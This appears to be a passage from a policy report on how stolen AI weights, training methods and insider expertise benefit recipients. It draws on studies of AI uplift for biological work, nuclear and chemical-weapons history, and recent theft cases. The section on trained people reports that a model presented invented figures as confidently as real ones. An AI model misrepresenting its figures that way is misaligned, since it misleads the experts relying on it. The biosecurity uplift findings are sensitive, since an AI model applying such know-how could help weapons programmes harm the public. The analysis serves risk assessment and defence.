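The observability of an insight is how much outsiders can work out about it from the product. When developers released reasoning models, rivals could see what the models were doing and build their own. A subtle change to the training process, however, may leave no visible sign. Hidden insights are the most attractive to a thief, because rivals can soon copy observable ones legally. They also give the recipient an advantage that the victim may never notice.

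How useful a leaked insight is depends mostly on what the recipient can apply it to. If a method halves the computing power needed to reach a given result, a recipient with 10,000 chips can train models as if it had 20,000. If it later expands to 30,000 chips, it can train as if it had 60,000, provided that the method still works on larger models and nobody has found a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and argue that it makes some insights more valuable than any single model. The same method gives a recipient with 100 chips the equivalent of 200, which is far too few to train a frontier model.

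The recipient also needs data and engineers. A method for filtering training data is useless without a large collection to filter, and engineers have to adapt the method to different chips and software and notice when it goes wrong.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to show that good methods can make up for weaker hardware. The company's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, although DeepSeek had trained them with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A thief with DeepSeek's finished methods could have skipped many of the experiments, but would still have needed a large cluster of chips for the final run and people who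 knew how to operate it. The example therefore supports RAND's argument that insights help a recipient do more with the resources it has but don't replace them.

Some insights take relatively few resources to apply. They include prompting methods, further training of a finished model, and the software that lets a model use tools, such as the leaked source code of Claude Code. Anyone can try them on an open-weight model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams or even individuals could use them to make public models more capable.

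### What twenty experts can establish

RAND's findings on how insights leak rest largely on the judgement of 20 specialists. Ten met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. They considered whether each class of attacker could use each route to an insight, and how well different defences would work. The researchers also reviewed published sources and interviewed eight experts to understand the reasons for the answers.

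Each expert gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined into scores on a five-point scale. A high score means that most of the experts thought a route feasible, not that an attack would be likely to succeed. With so few experts, replacing two or three of them could have changed the scores noticeably.

Most participants worked in security. RAND lists four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in spying through human contacts and three in hardware security, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. Their backgrounds affected their answers. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and similar physical measures were worth the cost, while most from intelligence considered them essential against a hostile state. A panel with more AI researchers might have reached a different view of which techniques are easy to explain in a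 conversation.

A panel like this helps find routes that a developer has overlooked. When people from rival professions agree, as they did on the danger from insiders, a developer has good reason to act even without statistics on actual thefts. But the panel did not rate how much stolen insights are worth to recipients, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to measure the effect of any particular theft. They argue from public examples such as DeepSeek that an insight can improve several generations of models, and that using it requires computing power and skilled staff. This is plausible, and the nuclear cases are consistent with it, but there are few if any public cases in which someone has traced a stolen insight into a rival's later models.

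### A gang, a company and a state

A criminal group, a company with a few hundred chips and a state with large data centres could do very different things with the same stolen weights and methods.

| Recipient | Weights alone | Methods alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Can run the model on a few rented machines | Can apply cheap methods to a public model or sell the rest | Can adapt the stolen model more skilfully |
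| Company with modest computing power | Can use the model internally, but risks exposure if it sells access | Can improve its own smaller models and cut its running costs | Can train good small models from the stolen one |
| State with large data centres | Can run thousands of copies at once | Can train better models of its own for several generations | Can use the model now while building its successor |

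A criminal group gains much more from weights than from most methods. It wants to commit fraud or break into computers soon, and it has no use for an efficient way to train a model because it could never afford the training. Its main difficulties are finding someone who can run the model and keeping the company that rents it computers from noticing. Stolen methods help if they make the model better at the group's particular crimes, but the unmodified model may be good enough for most purposes.

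The methods may be safer for the company to use than the weights. If the company sold access to a stolen model, the developer could test the service with secret prompts and take the evidence to court. If it applied a stolen training method to its own model, customers would notice only that the model had improved. The company's small training runs limit the benefit, although a method that makes a model cheaper to run would save it money immediately. If it also had the weights, it could use the stolen model to write millions of training examples for a smaller model. The smaller model would contain no stolen files, but most of its abilities might still come from the stolen one.

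A state can get more out of the same weights than anyone else. If one copy needs 16 chips, a state with 100,000 could run about 6,000 copies, each working on a different piece of software or intelligence target. The state could also let each copy spend longer on a problem. Bengio and colleagues note that giving models more computing power while they work on an answer has produced especially large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, science and software engineering.

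A state is also the recipient most likely to benefit from methods for years, because it can afford to keep training new models. How much it gains depends on what its own researchers already know. A country with strong AI companies may have discovered most of the stolen methods independently, though its researchers are also well placed to recognise the few they missed. Having both weights and methods makes learning easier, because engineers can follow the stolen recipe on a small scale and compare the result with the stolen model, which helps them find instructions they misunderstood. A similar kind of comparison helped centrifuge builders learn quickly.

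### Selling to someone stronger

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a weak recipient may sell to a stronger one, so a developer can't judge the danger from a theft only by what the thief could do with it. A gang that steals a training recipe could pass it to a state within days, and the state would get the full benefit without risking a break-in.

Weights are probably easier to sell than methods. A buyer can test a stolen model with a few questions before he pays. With a method, he faces a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962: he can't tell what the information is worth until he has seen it, and then he no longer needs to buy it. The seller might show results from a model trained with the method, but a weak group may not have one. It could instead offer the whole collection unseen at a low price, which a rich buyer may accept as a gamble.

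The seller can keep a copy, so a sale increases the number of holders. It may also change what each holder can do, if the buyer's engineers get the unfamiliar model working and the buyer gives the seller the software as part of the payment.

More people can also use a leak as computing becomes cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a theoretical study for RAND, models actors who compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As that cost falls, more of them find the capability worth having. A recipient of stolen weights avoids the largest cost, training, but still has to pay to run the model, and export controls and restrictions on cloud services can raise that cost. These measures matter most to a recipient who can barely afford the capability, such as the company with a few hundred chips, and do less to stop a state that already has its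 own data centres.

Sytsma concludes that these controls give governments a limited amount of time, which they should use to strengthen defences and to guard whatever else a person needs to turn an AI capability into harm. His framework is a simplified model, so it gives no date by which controls would fail. But it suggests what officials could monitor after a dangerous model has been stolen. For example, a group that wanted to use one to make a nerve agent would still have to buy chemicals and equip a laboratory, and officials can watch for that without knowing where the stolen file is.

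## Whether AI systems can stand in for missing experts

A recipient of leaked documents often lacks people who can explain them, adapt them to different equipment and work out why an attempt failed. The Soviet physicists who had Fuchs's papers could question him only through couriers. Today someone with a stolen file can give it to an AI system and keep asking questions. If a lack of skill is what mainly limits recipients, AI systems could make many leaks more useful than the older cases suggest. Most of the evidence comes from biology, where AI developers worry that their models could help someone make a weapon. Software needs separate treatment because an AI system can do much of the software work itself.

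### Written tests

Researchers call the improvement an AI system makes to what someone can do "uplift". Uplift on written tests is large. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, novices with AI models scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, those with models were about four times as accurate. Experts had taken four of the sets, and the novices with models outscored them on three. The models often did better alone, so the novices were not using them as effectively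 as they could have.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do the laboratory work. A written question describes a fault that somebody has already noticed, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice the fault and then describe it well enough for the model to help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

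### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' filters against dangerous questions turned off. The other half had only the internet. Everyone worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions or other guidance, and participants had to work out which materials they needed.

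The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 40.4 per cent would succeed with models and 18.8 per cent without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

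The group with AI models did better on most of the other measures. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, so the result is a good reason to run a bigger trial but a poor basis for policy.

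The comparison group also had help, from the internet. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information technology had already lowered the barrier that tacit knowledge presents to weapons makers. The trial therefore measured how much AI helps people who already have the internet, which is less than it helps people who have only a library.

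The study provides little evidence about trained people, because no participant had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The organisers also provided the equipment and materials, which a real group would have to get for itself. The novices had no leaked documents either. A recipient with a tested procedure would not have to ask a model to invent one, and could use the model just to explain the steps.

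### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial's low success rates do not prove that novices lacked manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, draws on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It concentrates on a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer.

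According to the original records, 56 people in the group with models ordered the right pieces, yet only 12 of them made the right product, which implies a success rate at the bench of 21 per cent. But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, which raises the rate to as much as 41 per cent. Much of the failure therefore came from the choice of pieces and method rather than from a lack of manual skill, and the models had often given bad advice.

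They also say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If so, a novice could do more today than in the trial. The 41 per cent may be too high, though, because the people who chose correctly were probably the more careful ones, and 17 of the 29 still failed with the right pieces and method.

Only another laboratory trial can settle this, and nobody appears to have published a completed one with 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November, describes a small trial without laboratory work, in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reflection checked each plan for 14 necessary elements and concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But it conceded that the sample was small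 and contained a significant outlier, so the trial doesn't support any conclusion. Reflection has begun laboratory trials, but they are at an early stage.

Part of the dispute comes from using "tacit knowledge" to describe very different skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also for SecureBio, arrange these skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques such as measuring small volumes of liquid take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Following a procedure reliably and recognising common faults take weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new equipment or diagnose an undocumented fault can take years. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the early skills. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, a series for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, argues that laboratory skill comes from working with a mentor and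 can't be learned from the internet.

The trial supports Jia and colleagues' view of the early skills. More than half of the participants without AI learned cell culture in eight weeks, although the organisers had expected it to be hard because students usually learn it from a mentor. The history of the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk supports Olvera's view of the later skills. Its staff spent years adapting a procedure to new equipment.

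Current models are weak at the later skills. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, took 20 decisions from the records of drug and genetics laboratories, showed AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked what to do next. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a programming environment.) The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria were based on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which uses simulations built mostly from real laboratory data, found a similar weakness. The strongest model averaged below 50 out of 100, and Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was to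 accept an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives.

Reilly and colleagues also used one-sentence hints to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. This matters for a leak because a developer's internal records are full of hints. A note that the team tried and abandoned an approach may not help a novice much, but it could point a model in the right direction.

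### What trained people gain

In June 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, a model it offers to the public with safeguards under the name Fable 5. Anthropic said that without the safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors, including expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons. It did not think the model could replace the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but it was much less sure of this than it had been with earlier models. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

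Anthropic's strongest evidence was an exercise in defending crops against an imaginary plant disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using AI models. After 16 hours, two of the general microbiologists' teams had produced better plans than all three specialist teams, though nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if the teams were equally good, the general microbiologists' teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much it helped. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

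The model did less well in Anthropic's other exercises. Five teams used it to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers said the model was too optimistic, chose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and often carried out a request after identifying a flaw in it. Chemists found that it presented invented figures as confidently as real ones, and that they could tell them apart only by working them out again. Doing that takes considerable skill, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the model gave more help to people with more expertise.

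Hong and colleagues likewise suggest that their results differ from those of the written tests because an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. If that is right, a leak combined with an AI adviser helps a state laboratory with competent but inexperienced staff more than it helps a handful of amateurs. Direct evidence is limited. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* urges researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though these will be harder to design. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic found scientists using Claude for worrying biological research. These cases show that trained people ask for such help, but not how much they gain from it.

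Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state that tried hard would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted abilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not think such states were prioritizing this. Anyone who stole both a model and a set of documents could use the model to explain the documents.

### Finding a way through stolen code

Size and disorder used to give a company's software some protection. The Reuters investigation in The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's main code repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some attackers, and that AI agents can now sift through that much material. Reuters cites no theft in which agents did this, but the claim is plausible because programmers already use them to find their way around unfamiliar code. A thief with a copy of the code could have an agent trace which parts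 depend on which, explain what they do and run them to check.

Know-how about software should be easier to rebuild than laboratory skill. An AI agent can do the work itself, so the result doesn't depend on a beginner carrying out its advice. A program that fails usually does so within seconds, often with an error message showing the line at fault. The agent can try again hundreds of times without using up any material, and a working copy behaves the same way as the original on suitable machines. Centrifuge builders learned quickly because they could examine their failures, and programmers get results far faster. The overnight rewrite of Claude Code shows how quickly software can be rebuilt.

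Within biology too, AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading agents matched or beat human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that agents can increasingly run some biological design software on their own, which also lets experts try far more designs.

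Agents are much further from running an AI company's research. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and the company said in June that the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. It also had not seen AI produce a lasting doubling in the pace of its progress. In September it still rated Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers. But a recipient of stolen methods has an easier job than the developer did, because it has to understand and repeat finished work. An agent that is poor at choosing research questions may still be good at that.

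One of Anthropic's tests comes close to this situation. Mythos 5 received measurements of some RNA sequences and had about two hours to predict how other sequences would perform and to design better ones. It did better than most of the 57 people who had taken the same test. In a second version, models also received eight scored reports from earlier attempts, and they improved on most measures. They had 24 hours instead of two, so the reports may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that an agent can make good use of another team's records when it can test its ideas on a computer.

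The advantage of using AI agents shrinks when tests are expensive. Some faults in AI training appear only in a full-scale run. Engineers who have seen such a run go wrong have experience that an agent can't gain by repeating small experiments, and the stolen code may not record what they learned.

### Materials, institutions and trust

Even perfect advice does not give a recipient everything they need. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a weapon requires facilities, materials and a series of physical steps, all of which must succeed. If each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is less than 1 per cent. She concludes that the odds remain very low even with help on some of the steps.

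By the same arithmetic, if AI made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing each would rise to 70 per cent and the chance of completing all seven would rise tenfold, to about 8 per cent. Hong and colleagues' estimate is too uncertain to support such a forecast, and they saw no improvement across the core sequence. But a small gain at every step would raise the overall chance much more than a large gain at one. A group that can repeat a failed step also has better odds than either calculation gives.

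Robots could take over some of the manual work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory owned by the American company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six months and more than 36,000 experiments, the project cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. People chose the goal, limited what the model could change and improved some of the ingredients. Few recipients could build such a laboratory, and any that rented time on somebody else's would risk discovery.

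Organisations are even harder to replace. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders promoted loyal followers and kept their teams apart, and a model can't diagnose a failure that frightened staff hide from it. Someone must also decide whether to believe the model, just as Khariton's team had to decide whether to believe Fuchs. But AI may reduce the need for trust in one way, because a small group that asks a model for help doesn't have to approach a specialist who might refuse and go to the police.

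## What former insiders do with what they know

As far as anyone can tell, most specialists who leave a weapons programme never sell what they know. The largest test came after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving tens of thousands of weapons scientists with shrinking pay and little to do. Western governments feared that many would move to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. No mass departure followed, but a few people did help foreign programmes, and a programme that is stuck may need only one or two specialists.

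### A survey of Russian scientists

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper on the survey. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports that a fifth of them would consider working in a "rogue" state. A Wilson Center summary of a lecture by Ball, which has the same title as the conference paper, adds that the scientists came from twenty institutes across Russia and that 21 per cent were likely to consider a move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. They would have worked there in their own fields, which might or might not have involved weapons, so 21 per cent is not the share who were ready to build a bomb.

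Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Those who had done weapons-related research were just as willing as the rest, which is mildly discouraging, because one might have hoped they would be more cautious about where their skills ended up.

The survey included no one from the main nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff mattered most, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the researchers into its institutes. A separate 2001 survey by Valentin Tikhonov for the Carnegie Endowment did reach the closed nuclear cities. He found that about one in seven of the nuclear specialists there wanted to work abroad, though not necessarily for a hostile state.

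Half of Ball and Gerber's respondents had received a Western research grant. Only 12 per cent of these grantees would consider going, compared with 25 per cent of the other respondents. These two figures average less than 21 per cent, so the summary's figure evidently reflects a different way of counting some answers. With about 300 people in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Ball concluded that "the programs work."

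The grants may not have caused the gap. A scientist who wins a Western grant probably has better contacts and prospects than one who doesn't, and may have been less tempted to begin with. The researchers could compare winners with failed applicants, but there were only about 70 of those among the 602. Grant holders also had more reason to give a reassuring answer. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which gave out many of the grants and wanted to know whether they worked, paid for the survey.

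Russian grants did not reduce willingness to leave, which counts in the Western programmes' favour. Money alone therefore probably does not explain the effect. Western grants also brought regular contact with foreign colleagues, which a scientist would have lost by selling his services to North Korea.

### What the scientists actually did

Agreeing to a hypothetical job is easier than taking a real one, which requires finding the employer, getting past the security service and moving a family to Pyongyang. Glenn Schweitzer, the ISTC's first director, wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. He knew many of these people, but he could count only the sales that had been discovered.

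Even if only a small share of specialists go to work for hostile governments, they can be dangerous. If a state has 10,000 weapons specialists, a fifth of them would consider working for a hostile government, and one in a hundred of those does it, that makes 20 people. The danger depends on what they know and whether they arrive together. In 1992, Russian officers stopped several dozen missile specialists who were about to fly to North Korea, which could have gained much of a design team at once.

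People can also pass on skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000), writing in *The Nonproliferation Review*, noted that the problem was increasingly foreigners coming to train at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A count of emigrants would have missed this kind of transfer, which is similar to how South Africa had gained much of its nuclear skill.

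### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

The Congressional Research Service (2005) describes two kinds of American help. The State Department managed science centres in Moscow and Kyiv, which gave scientists research grants so that they would not sell their knowledge. The Energy Department ran programmes that helped nuclear scientists and engineers find other work. Both gave former insiders an income they could lose, and the grants also gave the funder a reason to ask regularly what the scientists were working on.

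Choosing whom to pay was difficult. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined nearly a hundred projects under one Energy Department scheme and found that more than half of the scientists paid had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some institutes used the money to recruit and keep younger researchers. Older staff who stay on can then teach them their skills, so a programme meant to stop knowledge from spreading abroad can help preserve it at home.

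Paying weapons scientists to stay at their laboratories may be acceptable even though it helps preserve the capability. In the 1990s Russia was going to keep its weapons laboratories anyway, and a physicist with a salary in Snezhinsk was less of a worry than the same physicist without one. The arrangement looks worse when the aim is to eliminate a capability.

The evidence suggests that the programmes helped, but not how much. Few sales are known from the years they ran, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them. National pride, police supervision and reluctance to move to a poor dictatorship also kept people at home. Ball and Gerber's survey is probably the best evidence, but it measures only intentions. The programmes could also miss people who had already left their institutes to go into business.

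### A Soviet explosives expert in Iran

Vyacheslav Danilenko spent much of his career at Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two main Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories, where he became an expert on detonations and on using explosives to make tiny synthetic diamonds. After the Soviet collapse, he tried to build a diamond business in Ukraine. He worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002.

In November 2011 the IAEA reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert, whom it did not name, had helped Iran with explosives work relevant to a nuclear weapon. A member state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career in his own country's weapons programme. He confirmed to the agency, when they met, that he had been in Iran. His stated purpose was to help set up nanodiamond production, and he had also lectured on the physics of explosions. The Washington Post and David Albright's institute then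 identified him as Danilenko.

Danilenko denied it, telling the Russian newspaper Kommersant that he was not a nuclear physicist and was not the founder of Iran's nuclear programme. Neither statement rules out the help with explosives that the IAEA had described. His account of the diamonds was credible, though, because he had published on the subject for years and the process has commercial uses.

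Albright's institute thought it unlikely that Iranian officials with links to weapons research had hired Danilenko, a veteran of Chelyabinsk-70, only for his knowledge of making diamonds. Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer and former IAEA inspector, considered the diamond explanation plausible and criticised the agency for relying on thin evidence. In its final assessment of December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. These findings support the view that Iran wanted weapons-related expertise, but they do not establish what Danilenko knew about his employers' plans.

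Both sides could be partly right. An expert can teach a civilian technique in good faith to students who later use it for something else, and his contract will describe only the civilian purpose. An investigator looking for stolen papers or a guilty motive may find neither. Whatever the teacher intended, six years of access to his experience could be more useful to the recipient than a box of documents.

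### An offer from Project Coast

Project Coast was apartheid South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons programme. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran it from 1981 until the early 1990s, and the government ordered it closed before the country's first democratic election. Staff were supposed to destroy the biological material and put the technical records on discs that the state would keep locked away.

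Some of the programme's material survived in private hands. When police arrested Basson in 1997 on other charges, investigators found trunks of programme documents at an associate's home. Daan Goosen, a former head of the programme's biological laboratory, later revealed that he and some colleagues had kept bacterial strains. In 2002, through intermediaries with links to American intelligence, he offered the collection and the group's expertise to the US government. The Washington Post, which first reported the offer in April 2003, gave the terms as $5 million and permission for Goosen and up to 19 associates and relatives to settle in the United States. Goosen supplied a sample, but American officials turned the offer down.

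Goosen offered a buyer the material, the people who understood it and their working relationships with one another in a single package. He made the offer to a government that already had far better biologists and would probably have locked the strains away, so the case is evidence that former staff will try to sell, but it doesn't show that a hostile state bought anything. However, Goosen chose the buyer, and if he had chosen a different one, the South African government might have learned of the offer much later, because it had believed the collection no longer existed.

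South Africa had already tried another remedy with Basson. He had travelled to Libya several times, and American and British officials feared that he would sell his knowledge there. In 1995 Nelson Mandela's government took him back into the military medical service, where it could monitor him. The arrangement was uncomfortable because it rewarded the person who posed the risk, and it did not cover Goosen and his colleagues.

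### Hiring the team that built the machine

A single expert can help most when the recipient lacks one skill. To build a machine that depends on dozens of specialties, the recipient has to hire a team. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced computer chips. The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to block ASML from selling them to China.

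In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Its sources said former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The recruits included recently retired engineers and scientists of Chinese origin, some of whom worked at the laboratory under false names. Reuters found signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and housing subsidies. About a hundred recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from older lithography machines. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinated a wider network of firms and state institutes.

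The prototype could generate the required light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for one by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about eighteen years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to chips on the market. If the later date proves right, the Chinese project will have done the same in five years. The recruits would not explain all of the difference, because the project also had ASML parts to study, a great deal of money and the knowledge that such a machine can work.

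An engineer who knows ASML's light source may know little about its mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes to very high precision. Reuters identified the optics as one of the project's main remaining obstacles. The engineers could bring what they had learned at ASML, but not the skills of a supplier's workforce. The project's use of graduates also matters because former ASML staff can retire again or fall out with their managers. If a hundred younger people have learned from them by then, the project will no longer depend on them for those skills.

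The report relies on unnamed sources, and outsiders have not examined the prototype. Its account is still consistent with the slow start of the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, which also had experienced staff. An experienced team reduces the time spent learning but does not replace the rest of the industry.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* puts the total in the final indictment at more than 1,000, covering Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

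Meanwhile, he was looking for work in China. Rongshu, a young technology company, offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes from the indictment a Zhisuan document from that November, in which the company said that it had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The claim to experience would have been true even if he had never copied a file, and any engineer who had worked on the platform could have made it to investors. The files would have made it easier to replicate the platform as promised.

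In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on the espionage counts but upheld the trade-secret convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. The judge found too little evidence that Ding had this intent or knowledge while he was copying the files. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme later in 2023, after the copying had ended.

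Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), but at the sentencing on 1 September he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Perhaps both are fair, since a person can copy files methodically for a year without a workable plan for using them. The sentence was 12 months less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The guidelines had suggested six months at most.

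Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, and theft does not require the thief to profit, but the argument is still relevant to how much harm the theft did. If nobody outside Google ever worked with the files, what remains outside the company is mainly what Ding remembers, and he would have kept much of that if he had resigned honestly.

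MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network in October. Sanctions make it harder for a company to deal with American suppliers and banks, so they address his relationships with the people he dealt with in China, which his prison term does not. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

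### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, is charged with illegally intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not reached trial. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid a recorder in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors had not charged him with espionage or trade-secret theft by early December.

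Prosecutors made broader allegations against the former OpenAI engineer in a court filing of 23 November. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), they said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI that September. Many allegedly touched on what "may be trade secrets". Prosecutors also said he had AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, sorted by date and subject, and appeared to have uploaded at least some of the recordings to Dropbox. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, summarising a Financial Times report, puts the alleged total at more than 160 hours.

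Prosecutors also allege that he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government, including the communications minister. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the government and has given investigators access to his phone. The defence describes him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

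If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, the most important loss is what people said in meetings, which OpenAI's assurance leaves out. People explain things in meetings that they never write down, such as why they abandoned a project or which result they distrust. Someone who overhears a discussion will forget most of it, but a recording preserves the exact words, and a transcript lets a stranger search 160 hours for one topic. Police can seize the laptop and ask Dropbox who opened the files, but the reporting so far names nobody who received them. The case is therefore evidence of how an insider could collect spoken know-how, but not yet of what a recipient did with it.

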